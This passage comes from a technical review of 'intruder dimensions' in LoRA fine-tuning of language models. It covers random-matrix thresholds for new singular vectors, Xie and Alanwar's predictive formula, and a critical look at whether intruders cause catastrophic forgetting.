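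An experiment that trained only B fits this explanation. Shuttleworth and colleagues set A to a random matrix whose singular values all equal one, froze it, and found far fewer high-ranking intruders than in ordinary LoRA. With such an A, the product BA has the same singular values as B. When both factors are trained, the differences among their singular values can multiply. For example, if A and B each stretch two matching directions by 3 and 1, BA stretches them by 9 and 1, which concentrates the update in fewer directions.

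### Data, training time and the base model

On subsets of MNLI, a task about whether one sentence implies another, rank-8 adapters trained on more data had more intruder dimensions. At rank 1, the number hardly changed with dataset size. A larger dataset also means more training steps for the same number of epochs, so the rank-8 result may reflect longer training. Within a run, the number of intruders kept rising after test accuracy stopped improving. It had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy across the RoBERTa or LLaMA2-7B models, so someone who monitors only accuracy would not notice intruders forming. The counts were nearly the same across five random seeds.

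Intruders also accumulate over successive training rounds. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging the adapter into the weights after each task and starting a new one. Each task added new intruders, whereas full fine-tuning on the same sequence left the original singular vectors mostly recognisable.

The base model makes at least as much difference as the training settings. Xie and Alanwar used the same recipe to train rank-256 adapters for several models on mathematics. None of the matrices in OLMo-2-7B had an intruder, compared with 8% to 17% in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and 91% in Mistral-7B. Intruders also appeared in 45% of the matrices in Mamba-2.8B, which has no attention layers. The task mattered less, with shares on Mistral-7B of 79% for code, 68% for chat and 61% for summarisation.

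Full fine-tuning on the same data produced intruders in 0.5% of matrices in Qwen2.5-7B and none in Llama-3.1-8B. This agrees with the original finding, but LoRA also produces relatively few intruders in those two models. A fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B would be a harder test, but Xie and Alanwar do not report one.

### LoRA variants and sparse adapters

Shuttleworth and colleagues repeated the MNLI experiment with AdaLoRA, PiSSA, VeRA and LoRA+, a version of LoRA with separate learning rates for A and B. All four produced intruder dimensions. PiSSA produced many, which the researchers consider natural for a method that starts from the top singular vectors and modifies them. At rank 1, LoRA+ had almost the same counts as ordinary LoRA. At rank 64, the variants tended to have very few, as ordinary LoRA did. Each method ran with its own default settings, so the ranking of the methods may partly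 reflect their learning rates.

In the Mistral-7B measurements above, DoRA had almost the same share of affected matrices as LoRA at rank 64. rsLoRA divides α by the square root of the rank instead of the rank itself, which makes the multiplier larger. It raised the share from 66% to 96% on Mistral-7B and from about 1% to 66% on Qwen2.5-7B.

In 2026, Cadenhead and colleagues counted intruders for the sparse adapters they proposed and for several older methods. They tested RoBERTa-base on a grammar task and the image classifier ViT-Base on two image datasets. They compared three methods (standard LoRA, LoRA with a frozen A, and Cheap LoRA) with their chained versions, which train an adapter, merge it, and start another on the same task. Chained Cheap LoRA moves on to the next r columns of the matrix in each round. In all three experiments, every chained version had more intruders than its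 unchained counterpart, just as RoBERTa accumulated them over a sequence of different tasks. On RoBERTa, LoRA with a frozen A had relatively few intruders, in line with the earlier result for training B alone.

Full fine-tuning produced some of the lowest counts of intruder dimensions on RoBERTa but some of the highest on ViT-Base, for both image datasets. The contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning is well supported for language models but does not hold in general. Full fine-tuning can also produce a concentrated update, because a gradient step can change every entry of the matrix and still put most of the change into one direction.

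### How much the count depends on its definition

The threshold ε = 0.5 is loose, since the largest cosine expected by chance in 4,096 dimensions is about 0.06. An equal mixture of five old singular vectors counts as an intruder because its cosine with each of them is 1/√5, or about 0.45. An equal mixture of four has a cosine of exactly 0.5 with each, so it does not count. A vector that training has moderately rotated among a few old neighbours can therefore be counted as an intruder, as can one spread over thousands of old vectors.

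Lowering ε removes the moderate cases. Xie and Alanwar report that below about 0.15, few singular vectors count as intruders, so most of the intruders they counted are more similar to some original vector than a random vector would be.

The 100-dimensional example shows how ε and k interact. With ε = 0.5, the count is one whether k is 10 or 100. The update also turns the other 99 singular vectors, because the old singular values are so close together that neighbouring vectors mix easily. Those in the middle of the list turn the most, and their largest cosine falls to about 0.64. With ε = 0.7 and k = 100, about 25 of them would count as intruders too, although their singular values have hardly changed. With ε = 0.7 and k = 10, the count would still be one, because the vectors near the top turn less.

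In real models, the choice of k changes the number of intruders but usually not which method has more. Shuttleworth and colleagues found more intruders with LoRA than with full fine-tuning for almost any share of the singular vectors. On some tasks, though, full fine-tuning had more intruders than rank-1 LoRA when the count reached the last 20% of the vectors, which have the smallest singular values and contribute least to the output.

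Wang, Gu and Huang (2025), in *VeFA*, object to the cosine test itself. Reordering a layer's hidden units and adjusting the neighbouring weights to match leaves the network's function unchanged, but it changes the cosines between old and new singular vectors. In that case, a low cosine is not evidence of lost knowledge. This is mathematically correct, but fine-tuning starts from the original weights, and there is no reason to expect it to reorder the units. A reordering of the residual stream would also have to apply to every layer at once.

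They propose defining intruders as directions that lie almost entirely outside the old space. The definition uses enough of W's leading output axes to account for a chosen share of the sum of squared singular values. A unit vector in the tuned output space is an intruder if almost none of its squared length lies in the span of these axes. In the 100-dimensional example, a share of 95% keeps 95 axes. The all-ones direction has 95% of its squared length in their span, so it would not be an intruder.

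Wang and colleagues claim that reordering the outputs doesn't affect this definition because it depends only on subspaces. That holds only if the old subspace is the whole output space, in which case no direction can be an intruder. If the old subspace is instead the first coordinate axis, and a reordering swaps the first two outputs, the new direction is perpendicular to the old subspace and becomes an intruder.

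Their own method, VeFA, rescales the inputs of W and leaves W frozen, so its outputs stay in the column space of W. They conclude that it introduces no intruder dimensions. This follows under their definition, which treats W as if it had only its leading components, but not under the original definition, because rescaling the inputs can still rotate the singular vectors of the resulting matrix.

### Intruders and concept directions

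Both definitions describe weight matrices and do not involve a concept direction w. The number of intruders in a matrix does not determine how the reading along w changes.

The 100 outputs in the all-ones example can be treated as activations. The all-ones update gives the matrix one intruder, but its effect on the reading along w depends on w. If w is the difference between the first two coordinate axes, it is perpendicular to u, so the update doesn't change the reading for any input. If w is u, the update multiplies the reading by about six. The update along the first coordinate axis creates no intruder, yet it also multiplies the reading along that axis by about six. An intruder is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an update to disturb a given concept direction.

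The count also doesn't depend on the inputs, but an intruder's effect does. An intruder with singular value σ and input axis v adds σ(v·x) to the output along its own direction, which is large only if the input x has a large component along v. If the model's activations rarely have a large component along v, the intruder may change the output very little on ordinary text.

If a matrix does not write to the residual stream, as with query and key matrices, the cosine between its intruders and a concept direction in the stream is undefined. For matrices that do write to the stream, the inner products of the concept direction w with the columns of B are more informative than the number of intruders, because they depend on w.

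## How strong must an update be to create an intruder dimension?

In Xie and Alanwar's runs, the share of matrices with an intruder dimension ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the base model, the rank and the learning rate. They argue that most of this variation is explained by whether the update is stronger than a threshold that depends on the singular values of the original matrix. An update below the threshold hardly affects the top singular vectors, but a stronger one adds a new vector to them. The same effect occurs in random matrices, where the mathematics is well understood.

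### One added direction in a random matrix

Let W be a large n by n matrix whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/n. Its singular values lie between 0 and about 2, and become sparser near 2. Now add θuvᵀ, where u and v are random unit vectors and θ is the strength of the update. A natural guess is that u becomes prominent once θ exceeds 2, the largest singular value of W. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, derive the actual threshold, which is 1. For θ up to 1, the largest singular value stays at 2 in the limit of large n, and its output axis has a cosine of zero with u. For θ above 1, the limits are

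largest singular value: θ + 1/θ

squared cosine with u: 1 − 1/θ²

| Strength θ | Largest singular value | Cosine of its output axis with u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 2.03 | 0.55 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.94 |

For example, at θ = 1.5, the new singular value is 1.5 + 1/1.5 = 2.17, and the cosine is the square root of 1 − 1/2.25, or about 0.75. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the new axis would typically have a cosine of about 0.07 with the old top axis, so it would count as an intruder.

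The threshold is below 2 because W and the update act on an input together. W maps v to a vector of length about 1 that is nearly perpendicular to u. The update adds 1.5u, giving a length of √(1 + 2.25), or about 1.80, which is still less than 2. The tuned matrix stretches some other inputs more. W maps Wᵀu to an output with a component of about 1 along u, which is also the direction of the update's output. Adding two thirds of Wᵀu to v therefore gives an input that the tuned matrix stretches by a factor of 2.06. The largest factor for any input is 2.17.

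Below the threshold, the update is too thinly spread to have much effect on the top singular vectors. With n = 4,096 and θ = 0.5, it couples any two old singular vectors with a strength of about 0.5/4,096, or 0.0001. The largest singular values are typically a few thousandths apart, so this coupling barely mixes them. A new singular vector can form only through the combined contribution of all the old ones. For a square matrix, the condition for a new singular value z above the old ones is

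φ(z) = 1/θ

where φ(z) is the average of z/(z² − σᵢ²) over the old singular values σᵢ. In the random matrix, φ is 1 just above z = 2 and falls as z grows. If θ is below 1, then 1/θ is above 1 and the equation has no solution. If θ = 1.5, the equation becomes φ(z) = 0.667, and the solution is again z = 2.17.

The threshold therefore depends on how densely the singular values cluster near the top. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also work out the case where every singular value of W equals 1. φ then grows without limit near z = 1, so the threshold is zero and any update creates a new top singular value. For an update of strength 5, this value is 5.19. The 100-dimensional example in the previous section also had nearly equal singular values and an update of strength 5, but its top singular value was about 6. It was larger because that update used the same vector u for input and output, and W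 already mapped u almost to itself, so the effects of W and the update added directly, which they don't do when u and v are random.

An update creates an intruder dimension only above a threshold strength, but it adds θ(v·x)u to the output at any strength. An adapter can therefore disturb a concept direction while staying well below the threshold.

### A threshold for real weight matrices

Trained weight matrices have different singular values from Gaussian ones, and many are not square. Xie and Alanwar apply the same theory to the measured singular values of each matrix. If the matrix has p singular values, and c is the ratio of its shorter side to its longer side, they compute

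φ(z) = (1/p) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

D(z) = φ(z) [c φ(z) + (1 − c)/z]

θ̄ = 1/√D(z₀)

where z₀ is a point just above the largest singular value. For a square matrix, D is φ squared and θ̄ is 1/φ(z₀), which gives 1 for the random matrix above.

To compare θ̄ with a trained adapter, they multiply the whole update by an adjustable factor s, so that s = 1 is the adapter as trained. An intruder should appear at the critical scale

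s* = θ̄ / (spike strength)

The spike strength is the largest singular value of (α/r)BA. If s* is 2, the adapter would have to be twice as strong to create an intruder dimension in the weight matrix. If s* is below 1, the weight matrix should already have one. θ̄ depends only on the original weights, so one can compute it before training, but s* also requires the spike strength of a trained adapter, or a guess at it.

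The formula assumes that the update is in "free position", meaning that its main input and output directions overlap about equally with all the old singular vectors, and that the input overlaps are not systematically related to the output overlaps. This assumption is doubtful for a trained adapter because gradient descent builds B from error vectors and turns A towards the training inputs.

The formula is very accurate for artificial updates that satisfy the assumption. Xie and Alanwar added single random directions of strength 2θ̄ to matrices of Qwen2.5-7B, so intruders should appear at s = 0.5, and the median measured value was 0.500. When they spread an update of the same total size over 16 random directions, each direction was a quarter as strong, but intruders appeared at about three times the strength rather than four, because only one of the 16 directions has to cross the threshold.

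The evaluation point z₀ is a weaker part of the method. A real matrix has finitely many singular values, so φ goes to infinity as z approaches the largest one, σ₁, and setting z₀ to σ₁ would make θ̄ zero for every matrix. Xie and Alanwar therefore use z₀ = σ₁(1 + δ) with a small δ. They varied δ from 0.0001 to 0.03 and divided the largest resulting θ̄ by the smallest. The median ratio was between 2.2 and 2.4 in five of their models and between 3.4 and 4.3 in the other two, well under the limit of 10 they had set in advance. They consider this stable, but in a typical matrix the choice of δ can move the prediction by more than a factor of two, which is the margin of error they allow when counting a prediction as correct. They give no default δ when they describe the formula.

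### The test on trained adapters

The main test used 18 adapters on seven base models, trained at ranks 16 and 256. For each adapted matrix, Xie and Alanwar tried 25 values of s covering a hundredfold range and recorded the first value at which an intruder dimension appeared by the usual criterion, for a total of 9,840 scans. They set the formula and the pass marks in their analysis code before the test, but did not register them publicly.

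The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one for 82% of matrices, above the pass mark of 70%. The rank correlation between predicted and measured thresholds within an adapter averaged 0.66, with a 95% interval of 0.58 to 0.74 that extended slightly below the pass mark of 0.6. The formula also separated matrices that have an intruder at s = 1 from those that do not, with an average AUROC of 0.89 over the 14 adapters that had both kinds.

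Nearly two thirds of the scans came from the two adapters on OLMoE, a model with 64 expert networks in each layer. The formula was right for 98% to 99% of matrices in these adapters. The overall figure weights all adapters equally, so OLMoE's large share of the scans does not inflate it. The formula did worst on OLMo-2-7B, where about 70% of matrices were within a factor of two and rank correlations were below 0.4.

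Two simpler predictors make the 82% less impressive. One assigns every matrix the median measured threshold of its own adapter. It was within a factor of two for 83% of matrices, because thresholds vary little within an adapter. But it requires the measurements it is supposed to predict, and it cannot rank the matrices. The other comes from Shuttleworth and colleagues, who noted that adding a random direction should create an intruder if its strength exceeds the largest singular value of W. They offered this as an illustration and did not claim that a weaker update would fail. When used as a threshold, the largest singular value was within a factor of two for 71% of matrices, and its rank correlation of 0.72 was slightly better than the new formula's.

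| Predictor | Within a factor of two | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| θ̄, evaluated just above the largest singular value | 82% | 0.66 |
| Geometric mean of two versions of θ̄ | 98% | 0.83 |
| Largest singular value of W | 71% | 0.72 |
| Median measured threshold of the same adapter | 83% | None |

The strongest evidence for the formula is probably the AUROC and the formula's absolute scale, which needs no fitting. Xie and Alanwar do not give an AUROC for the largest singular value alone, which would be the most useful comparison.

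Much of the error in ranking comes from matrices with a few isolated, very large singular values. In the attention output matrices of OLMo-2, the largest singular value is 3.7 times the top of the main group, and intruders appeared at about a third of the predicted strength. This happens because a new singular vector counts as an intruder once it reaches the top 10, even if a few old ones still rank above it. A second version of θ̄ ignores the isolated values and starts just above the main group. It ranked the matrices much better, with an average correlation of 0.90, but tended to predict intruders at too low a strength. The geometric mean of the two versions had almost no bias and was within a factor of two of the observed strength for 98% of matrices.

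They chose this combination after seeing the results on their own adapters, so a fairer test is its performance on six adapters that other people had trained and published. On those, it was within a factor of two for 99.7% of matrices, compared with 81% for the original version. The original version performed similarly on another 59 runs covering more models, tasks and settings, averaging between 80% and 96% depending on the group.

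The same two researchers ran all of these scans, and the paper is a July 2026 preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. As of October 2026, no one else appears to have replicated the results.

### Real intruders arrive early

Intruders in trained adapters tend to appear at a lower strength than the formula predicts. The measured threshold was below the prediction in 22 of 24 adapters, and the median was lower by a factor of about 1.2 on Qwen and Mistral and 1.5 on Llama and OLMo-2. The scans cannot have caused this gap, because they record the first tested strength that has an intruder and so can only place the threshold slightly too high.

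Xie and Alanwar explain most of the gap between the predicted and measured thresholds with two corrections. In 3,992 scans, the median measured threshold was 0.80 times the prediction. Replacing the assumption of equal overlaps with the measured overlaps between the update's top direction and the old singular vectors raised the ratio to 0.90. Also considering the update's other directions, and using whichever crossed its threshold first, raised it to 0.95. Both corrections require the trained adapter, so they cannot improve a forecast made before training.

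An update with a spike strength just under θ̄ can therefore still create an intruder dimension. Across 19 Mistral-7B adapters with different settings, about half of the matrices had an intruder when the spike strength was 0.61 times θ̄. Across all 53 adapters in this analysis, about half of the matrices had one at 0.85 times θ̄.

The formula also helps explain the effects of rank and learning rate, because these settings change the spike strength but not θ̄. On Mistral-7B, where intruders became more common at higher ranks, the typical spike strength rose from 0.72 to 1.14 times the median threshold between ranks 8 and 256. Halving the learning rate at rank 256 raised the median measured critical scale from 0.65 to 1.49, so the typical matrix went from having an intruder to needing an update about 1.5 times as strong to create one. For a rank-16 adapter on OLMo-2, the median critical scale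 was 4.78, consistent with the absence of intruders in that model. The next section covers how Xie and Alanwar use the thresholds to pick matrices for interventions and to cap the strength of adapters.

### Full fine-tuning stays far below the threshold

Full fine-tuning can change a matrix in every direction, and in language models it seems to use many of them. Xie and Alanwar found that the updates in their fully fine-tuned models had an effective spread of about 385 directions in Qwen2.5-7B and 345 in Llama-3.1-8B. They also measured the largest singular value of the part of each update that lies outside the original matrix's leading singular directions. The median was 0.005 times θ̄ in Qwen and 0.008 times θ̄ in Llama, which is more than 100 times too weak to create an intruder. All 420 matrices were below their thresholds, but one Qwen matrix (0.5%) still had an intruder, which the formula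 does not explain.

They attribute the contrast with LoRA to this spread, and say that LoRA concentrates a comparable amount of change into at most r directions. Based on their numbers, this seems to be only part of the explanation. An update spread evenly over 385 directions has a total size (the square root of the sum of its squared singular values) of about 20 times its largest singular value. If the largest is 0.005 times θ̄, the total is about 0.1 times θ̄. Even concentrated in one direction, that change would be about ten times too weak to create an intruder dimension. The measurement leaves out the leading singular directions, so the update may be larger if much of it lies along them. If not, full fine-tuning must also have made a smaller overall change than the LoRA runs that crossed the threshold.

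A lower learning rate would be one reason for a smaller change. For RoBERTa, Shuttleworth and colleagues used a rate of 0.00001 for full fine-tuning. This was less than a hundredth of their rate for LoRA at rank 1, but about half their rate at rank 64, where LoRA had few or no intruder dimensions.

Strong, concentrated updates could explain the high intruder counts in the fully fine-tuned image classifier ViT-Base. One could check this by comparing the largest singular value of each update with θ̄.

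### Two other theories

Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, also find critical strengths, but for activations instead of singular vectors. They study a simplified transformer in which every layer has the same single attention head. As tokens pass through the layers, they behave like particles that attract each other and form clusters. The researchers treat any movement of these clusters after fine-tuning as a proxy for forgetting.

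In this model, random updates that differ from layer to layer average out if their size is well below the square root of the number of layers, but have a lasting effect once they reach about that size. If the same small update applies at every layer, the tokens can stay near their old clusters for many layers and then leave them. Measurements on Qwen3-0.6B loosely fit this account. Koubbi and colleagues recorded the first layer at which an adapter changed the activations by more than 20%. During training, that layer moved from about layer 28, the end of the network, to about layer 16.

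One experiment by Koubbi and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the idea that intruders drive forgetting. They added random matrices of ranks 4 to 256 to the same model and measured its loss on ordinary text. The loss depended on the total size of the addition but not on its rank. At equal total size, the largest singular value of a rank-4 matrix is several times that of a rank-256 matrix, so the rank-4 matrix should cross the intruder threshold much sooner and, if intruders drive forgetting, do more damage. Rank mattered for trained adapters, which they attribute to the directions that training selects. The read subspaces of trained adapters overlapped more than random subspaces with the top input axis of the value matrix, and for ranks 8 and 32 the overlap grew during training.

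In *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning causes forgetting if it lets a matrix produce outputs outside its original column space. Their theory has no critical strength. Their method, GAIN, rescales the inputs of W by a trained diagonal matrix S, so the tuned matrix WS can't produce such outputs. They trained five models, with 774 million to 70 billion parameters, on eight kinds of text one after another. The version of GAIN that also covers the feed-forward layers improved perplexity on the earlier kinds by 7% to 13%, while LoRA made it 18% to 36% worse.

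The column space can't explain these striking results, because a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with no zero singular values can already produce every possible output, so no update can take it outside its column space. Yao and colleagues also measured how much the subspaces spanned by the top 10 singular vectors before and after training overlapped, and found 0.91 for rescaling and 0.53 for LoRA. If rescaling left the singular vectors unchanged, as they claim, its overlap would be complete.

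The strength of the update is a simpler explanation. In the basic version of GAIN on GPT-2 Large, all the trained scaling factors were between 0.94 and 1.06, so the largest singular value of the change was at most 6% of that of W. In the random matrix with a threshold of 1, this would be a strength of at most 0.12. This version also learned less than LoRA. Its perplexity on medical text fell by 2.9% after the first round of training, compared with 9.8% for LoRA. The column-space theory also doesn't distinguish LoRA from full fine-tuning, since both add a matrix to W.

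## Do intruder dimensions cause forgetting?

Fine-tuned models often forget, doing worse on their pretraining text or on unrelated tasks. Shuttleworth and colleagues argue that intruder dimensions cause this. In their experiments, shrinking the intruders reduced forgetting, but it also shrank the update, and smaller updates usually cause less forgetting anyway. Intruders can't be the only cause, because full fine-tuning of RoBERTa produced almost none and still led to more forgetting than LoRA on all six of their tasks.

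### The correlation with the intruder count

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters for RoBERTa-base on MNLI at several learning rates. After each epoch, they counted the intruders and measured the model's loss on a sample of its pretraining text. The Spearman rank correlation between the number of intruders and this loss was 0.971. For LLaMA2-7B models trained on mathematics or code, it was 0.59 (p = 0.0006). The correlations between the number of intruders and task accuracy were −0.34 and −0.32, and neither was statistically significant.

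These p-values correspond to about 15 measurements for RoBERTa and 30 for LLaMA2-7B. Many of the measurements come from the same run at successive epochs, so they are not independent, and anything that grows during training would tend to correlate with forgetting. The size of the update is an obvious candidate, and it also grows with the learning rate. There are also too few points for the accuracy results to rule out a moderate relationship.

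The intruder count is also a coarse measure. In RoBERTa-large, Wang and colleagues found that a moderate number of intruders carried a substantial part of the update's magnitude in some layers, while other layers showed the reverse.

### Shrinking the intruders

To test for causation, Shuttleworth and colleagues took the highest-ranking intruder in each tuned matrix, with singular value σ and axes u and v, and rescaled it by a factor λ:

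W + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Setting λ = 1 leaves the intruder unchanged, and setting λ = 0 removes it. The researchers scaled the intruders this way in every matrix that had one, without retraining. In the LLaMA2-7B results below, forgetting is the rise in loss on pretraining text caused by fine-tuning, and all figures are percentage changes from the unmodified fine-tuned model.

| Training data | Rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
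|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 16 | −2.7% | −28.2% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| MetaMath | 64 | +0.3% | −14.2% | −5.8% | −29.1% |
| MetaMath | 256 | +0.5% | −15.5% | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Magicoder (code) | 16 | −0.1% | −13.2% | −1.6% | −37.5% |
| Magicoder | 64 | +0.3% | −4.3% | −5.0% | −12.7% |
| Magicoder | 256 | −0.9% | −7.0% | −4.3% | −12.8% |

Shuttleworth and colleagues highlight the rank-256 MetaMath adapter, where rescaling the intruder dimensions with λ = 0.3 removed a third of the forgetting with almost no loss of accuracy. This is a favourable case, since the rank-16 adapter lost 15% of its accuracy at the same λ. Milder rescaling rarely reduced accuracy by much. Enlarging the intruder dimensions in RoBERTa increased forgetting but changed accuracy little.

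A control experiment rescaled a neighbouring singular vector that came from the original matrix and had a singular value similar to the intruder's. Shrinking this vector made forgetting worse, so the model does not simply tolerate, or benefit from, the loss of any large component. However, shrinking an intruder moves the weights back towards the original model, whereas shrinking an original vector moves them further away.

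The random matrix from the previous section shows the difference. An update of strength 1.5 puts the tuned matrix at a distance of 1.5 from the original, measured as the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries. Rescaling the intruder by 0.7 reduces the distance to 1.26, while rescaling an old vector with singular value 2 by the same factor increases it to about 1.62. Removing the intruder increases the distance to 1.83, because the intruder's component also contains part of the original matrix. Shrinking the intruder too far could explain why, for a rank-1 RoBERTa adapter trained on MNLI, λ = 0.1 removed less forgetting than λ = 0.3 (13.3% against 14.5%).

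The intervention therefore shows that the intruder's part of the update contributes to forgetting, and that its full strength often isn't necessary for the task. A more informative control would scale down the whole adapter until the weights were as close to the original as they are after the intervention, and compare the forgetting.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on code and mathematics, and established the usual view that LoRA causes less forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that this still held when both methods fine-tuned RoBERTa to the same accuracy. At high learning rates, however, the LoRA models had many intruder dimensions and forgot more than the fully fine-tuned model.

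The order also reversed when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained models on six tasks in sequence. After each task they tested the model on all six, retraining the final classification layer each time. LoRA models of every rank lost performance on earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned model, and the lowest ranks lost it fastest. The researchers attribute this to intruders accumulating from task to task. But if this experiment used the same settings as their single-task runs, the lowest ranks also had the highest learning rates.

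*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) reports the opposite. On a sequence of four tasks with BERT-base, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with rank-8 LoRA. Both methods used a learning rate of 0.00002, which is low for LoRA. Despite forgetting less, LoRA had lower final accuracy, 59.5% against 64.5%. Adding back the points lost on the three earlier tasks implies that accuracy just after training on each task averaged about 79% with full fine-tuning and 60% with LoRA, so the LoRA models had much less accuracy to lose.

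The gap in forgetting can disappear when both methods learn the same amount. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared a rank-16 LoRA adapter with full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Both models learned 168 new items on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, while the fully fine-tuned model forgot 188 and the LoRA model forgot 176. On a medical test, the LoRA model forgot slightly more.

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, varied the learning rate for both LoRA and full fine-tuning and measured learning and forgetting at many points during training. On GPT-2, when full fine-tuning used the same optimizer as pretraining, every LoRA checkpoint could be matched with a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. The result was similar for Llama-2-7B on mathematics. They also reproduced Biderman and colleagues' finding when they kept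 only the learning rate that was best for the new task, so the two results are compatible.

Lowering the learning rate doesn't always close the gap in forgetting between full fine-tuning and LoRA. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on satellite images. Full fine-tuning kept 41.2% of the model's accuracy on everyday images and LoRA kept 86.4%, though both reached similar accuracy on the new task (97.2% and 95.2%). Even at the lowest of four learning rates, full fine-tuning kept only 55.0%.

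These comparisons are weak evidence for or against the claim that intruder dimensions cause forgetting, because the methods also differ in learning rate, how much they learn, and how much they change the model.

### Capping the strength of each matrix

To limit forgetting, Xie and Alanwar lower α for each matrix so that its update should finish at no more than 0.7 times their threshold θ̄, the strength at which they expect an intruder to appear. This requires one earlier run to estimate how strong the updates become. They tried it on the rank-256 adapter for Mistral-7B, where 91% of matrices had an intruder. They measured forgetting as the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text, and also tested the models on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test on which the original model scored 62.6%.

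| Mistral-7B, rank 256 | Rise in perplexity | HellaSwag | Mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 4.71 | 53.4% | 64.6% |
| α lowered using the thresholds | 1.77 | 57.8–58.5% | 66.0–68.4% |
| Default α, half the learning rate | 1.12 | 59.0% | 68.8% |

The cap reduced forgetting by 62% without hurting the new task, but lowering α equally in every matrix, to the same average strength, worked about as well. The per-matrix cap had a 16% advantage in perplexity, which Xie and Alanwar consider within noise, and their accuracy scores showed no clear difference. Halving the learning rate, which requires no thresholds, reduced forgetting even more. All three changes make the update smaller, so its overall size may explain much of the benefit. Xie and Alanwar conclude that the decisive gain comes from the global scale, and present the thresholds as a way to choose that scale without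 several trial runs.

Their results on Qwen2.5-7B, where few matrices had intruders, also suggest that forgetting depends on the size of the updates. The cap had no effect there, as expected if the updates were already weak enough, but halving the learning rate lowered the rise in perplexity from 0.35 to 0.14. That reduction is small in absolute terms, but at 60% it is proportionally about the same as the cap achieved on Mistral. Strengthening the weaker updates towards their thresholds instead increased the rise to 0.99.

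*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) found that simply lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting but left accuracy on the new task uncompetitive. It proposes lowering the rate mainly when the loss is high. The Mistral model's accuracy remained competitive at a lower rate, possibly because its default rate was too high.

The learning rate may also affect forgetting in ways other than changing the size of the update. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) trained four models of about a billion parameters at several rates and found less forgetting at lower rates for the same training loss. It argues that differences in update size cannot trivially explain this, since all the runs moved equally far with respect to the training objective. But two models can reach the same loss at very different distances from the original weights,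 so the argument doesn't rule out update size as the explanation.

Two theoretical accounts of forgetting also rely on the size of the update. In *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, Wi and Park (2026) derive a bound that links forgetting to the update's total size, whether or not any singular vector is new. The bound may be very loose, because it is multiplied by the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix of the model's sensitivities, which is usually close to zero in large networks. Their experiments are more persuasive. The adapter's singular values grew during training as RoBERTa's accuracy on pretraining text fell, and limiting them reduced forgetting. But limiting them makes intruders less likely and also makes the update smaller, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

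*A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2026) studies linear classifiers and finds more forgetting when the adapter is larger relative to the original weights. It defines forgetting as a fall in the normalised margin, which is the margin on pretraining data divided by the size of the weight matrix. In the paper's main setting, the new inputs are perpendicular to the old ones, so the adapter leaves every old output unchanged and the classifier makes no new mistakes on the old data. The normalised margin falls only because the matrix has grown.

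### Comparisons at equal size

A few experiments separate the size of a change from its placement. Xie and Alanwar divided each adapter's matrices into those above their predicted thresholds and those below. They then applied one group's updates at a time, scaled so that both groups' updates had the same total size. With the Mistral adapter at twice its trained strength, the updates above threshold raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while those below raised it to 39.

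This 240-fold gap is less impressive than it sounds, because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. The loss itself rose by about 7.6 in one case and 2.1 in the other, a ratio of 3.6. The groups were also extremely unequal, since 221 of the 224 matrices of the kind they adapted in Mistral-7B were above the threshold, leaving three. To match the total size of the larger group's update, each of those three would need an update nearly nine times as large as is typical in that group. The experiment therefore compares a change across almost the whole model with a very large change in three matrices.

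Qwen2.5-7B is a better test because the groups had 143 and 53 matrices. At four times the trained strength, perplexity rose by 4.20 with the updates above threshold and by 2.69 with those below, a ratio of 1.56. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio was about 1.5. Xie and Alanwar regard these ratios as lower bounds because the scaling also pushed some matrices in the below-threshold group over their thresholds. However, thresholds are low where the original singular values are small, so an update above threshold tends to be large relative to the matrix it modifies, even when the total size of the updates is matched.

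They also scaled 16 adapters up and down to find the strength at which perplexity reached 1.5 times its original value. This strength correlated at 0.86 with the strength at which the adapter's median matrix gained an intruder. But both strengths are multiples of the adapter's trained strength, so an adapter with a large update would reach both at low multiples even if intruders did no harm. In later runs on SmolLM2-1.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, perplexity reached 1.5 times its original value at half the strength at which the median matrix gained an intruder, or less.

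Xie and Alanwar's artificial updates could provide a cleaner test, because they all had the same total size. But Xie and Alanwar report only whether these updates created intruders, not how they affected the model's predictions. Koubbi and colleagues measured the loss for their random matrices and found that rank made no difference when total size was equal.

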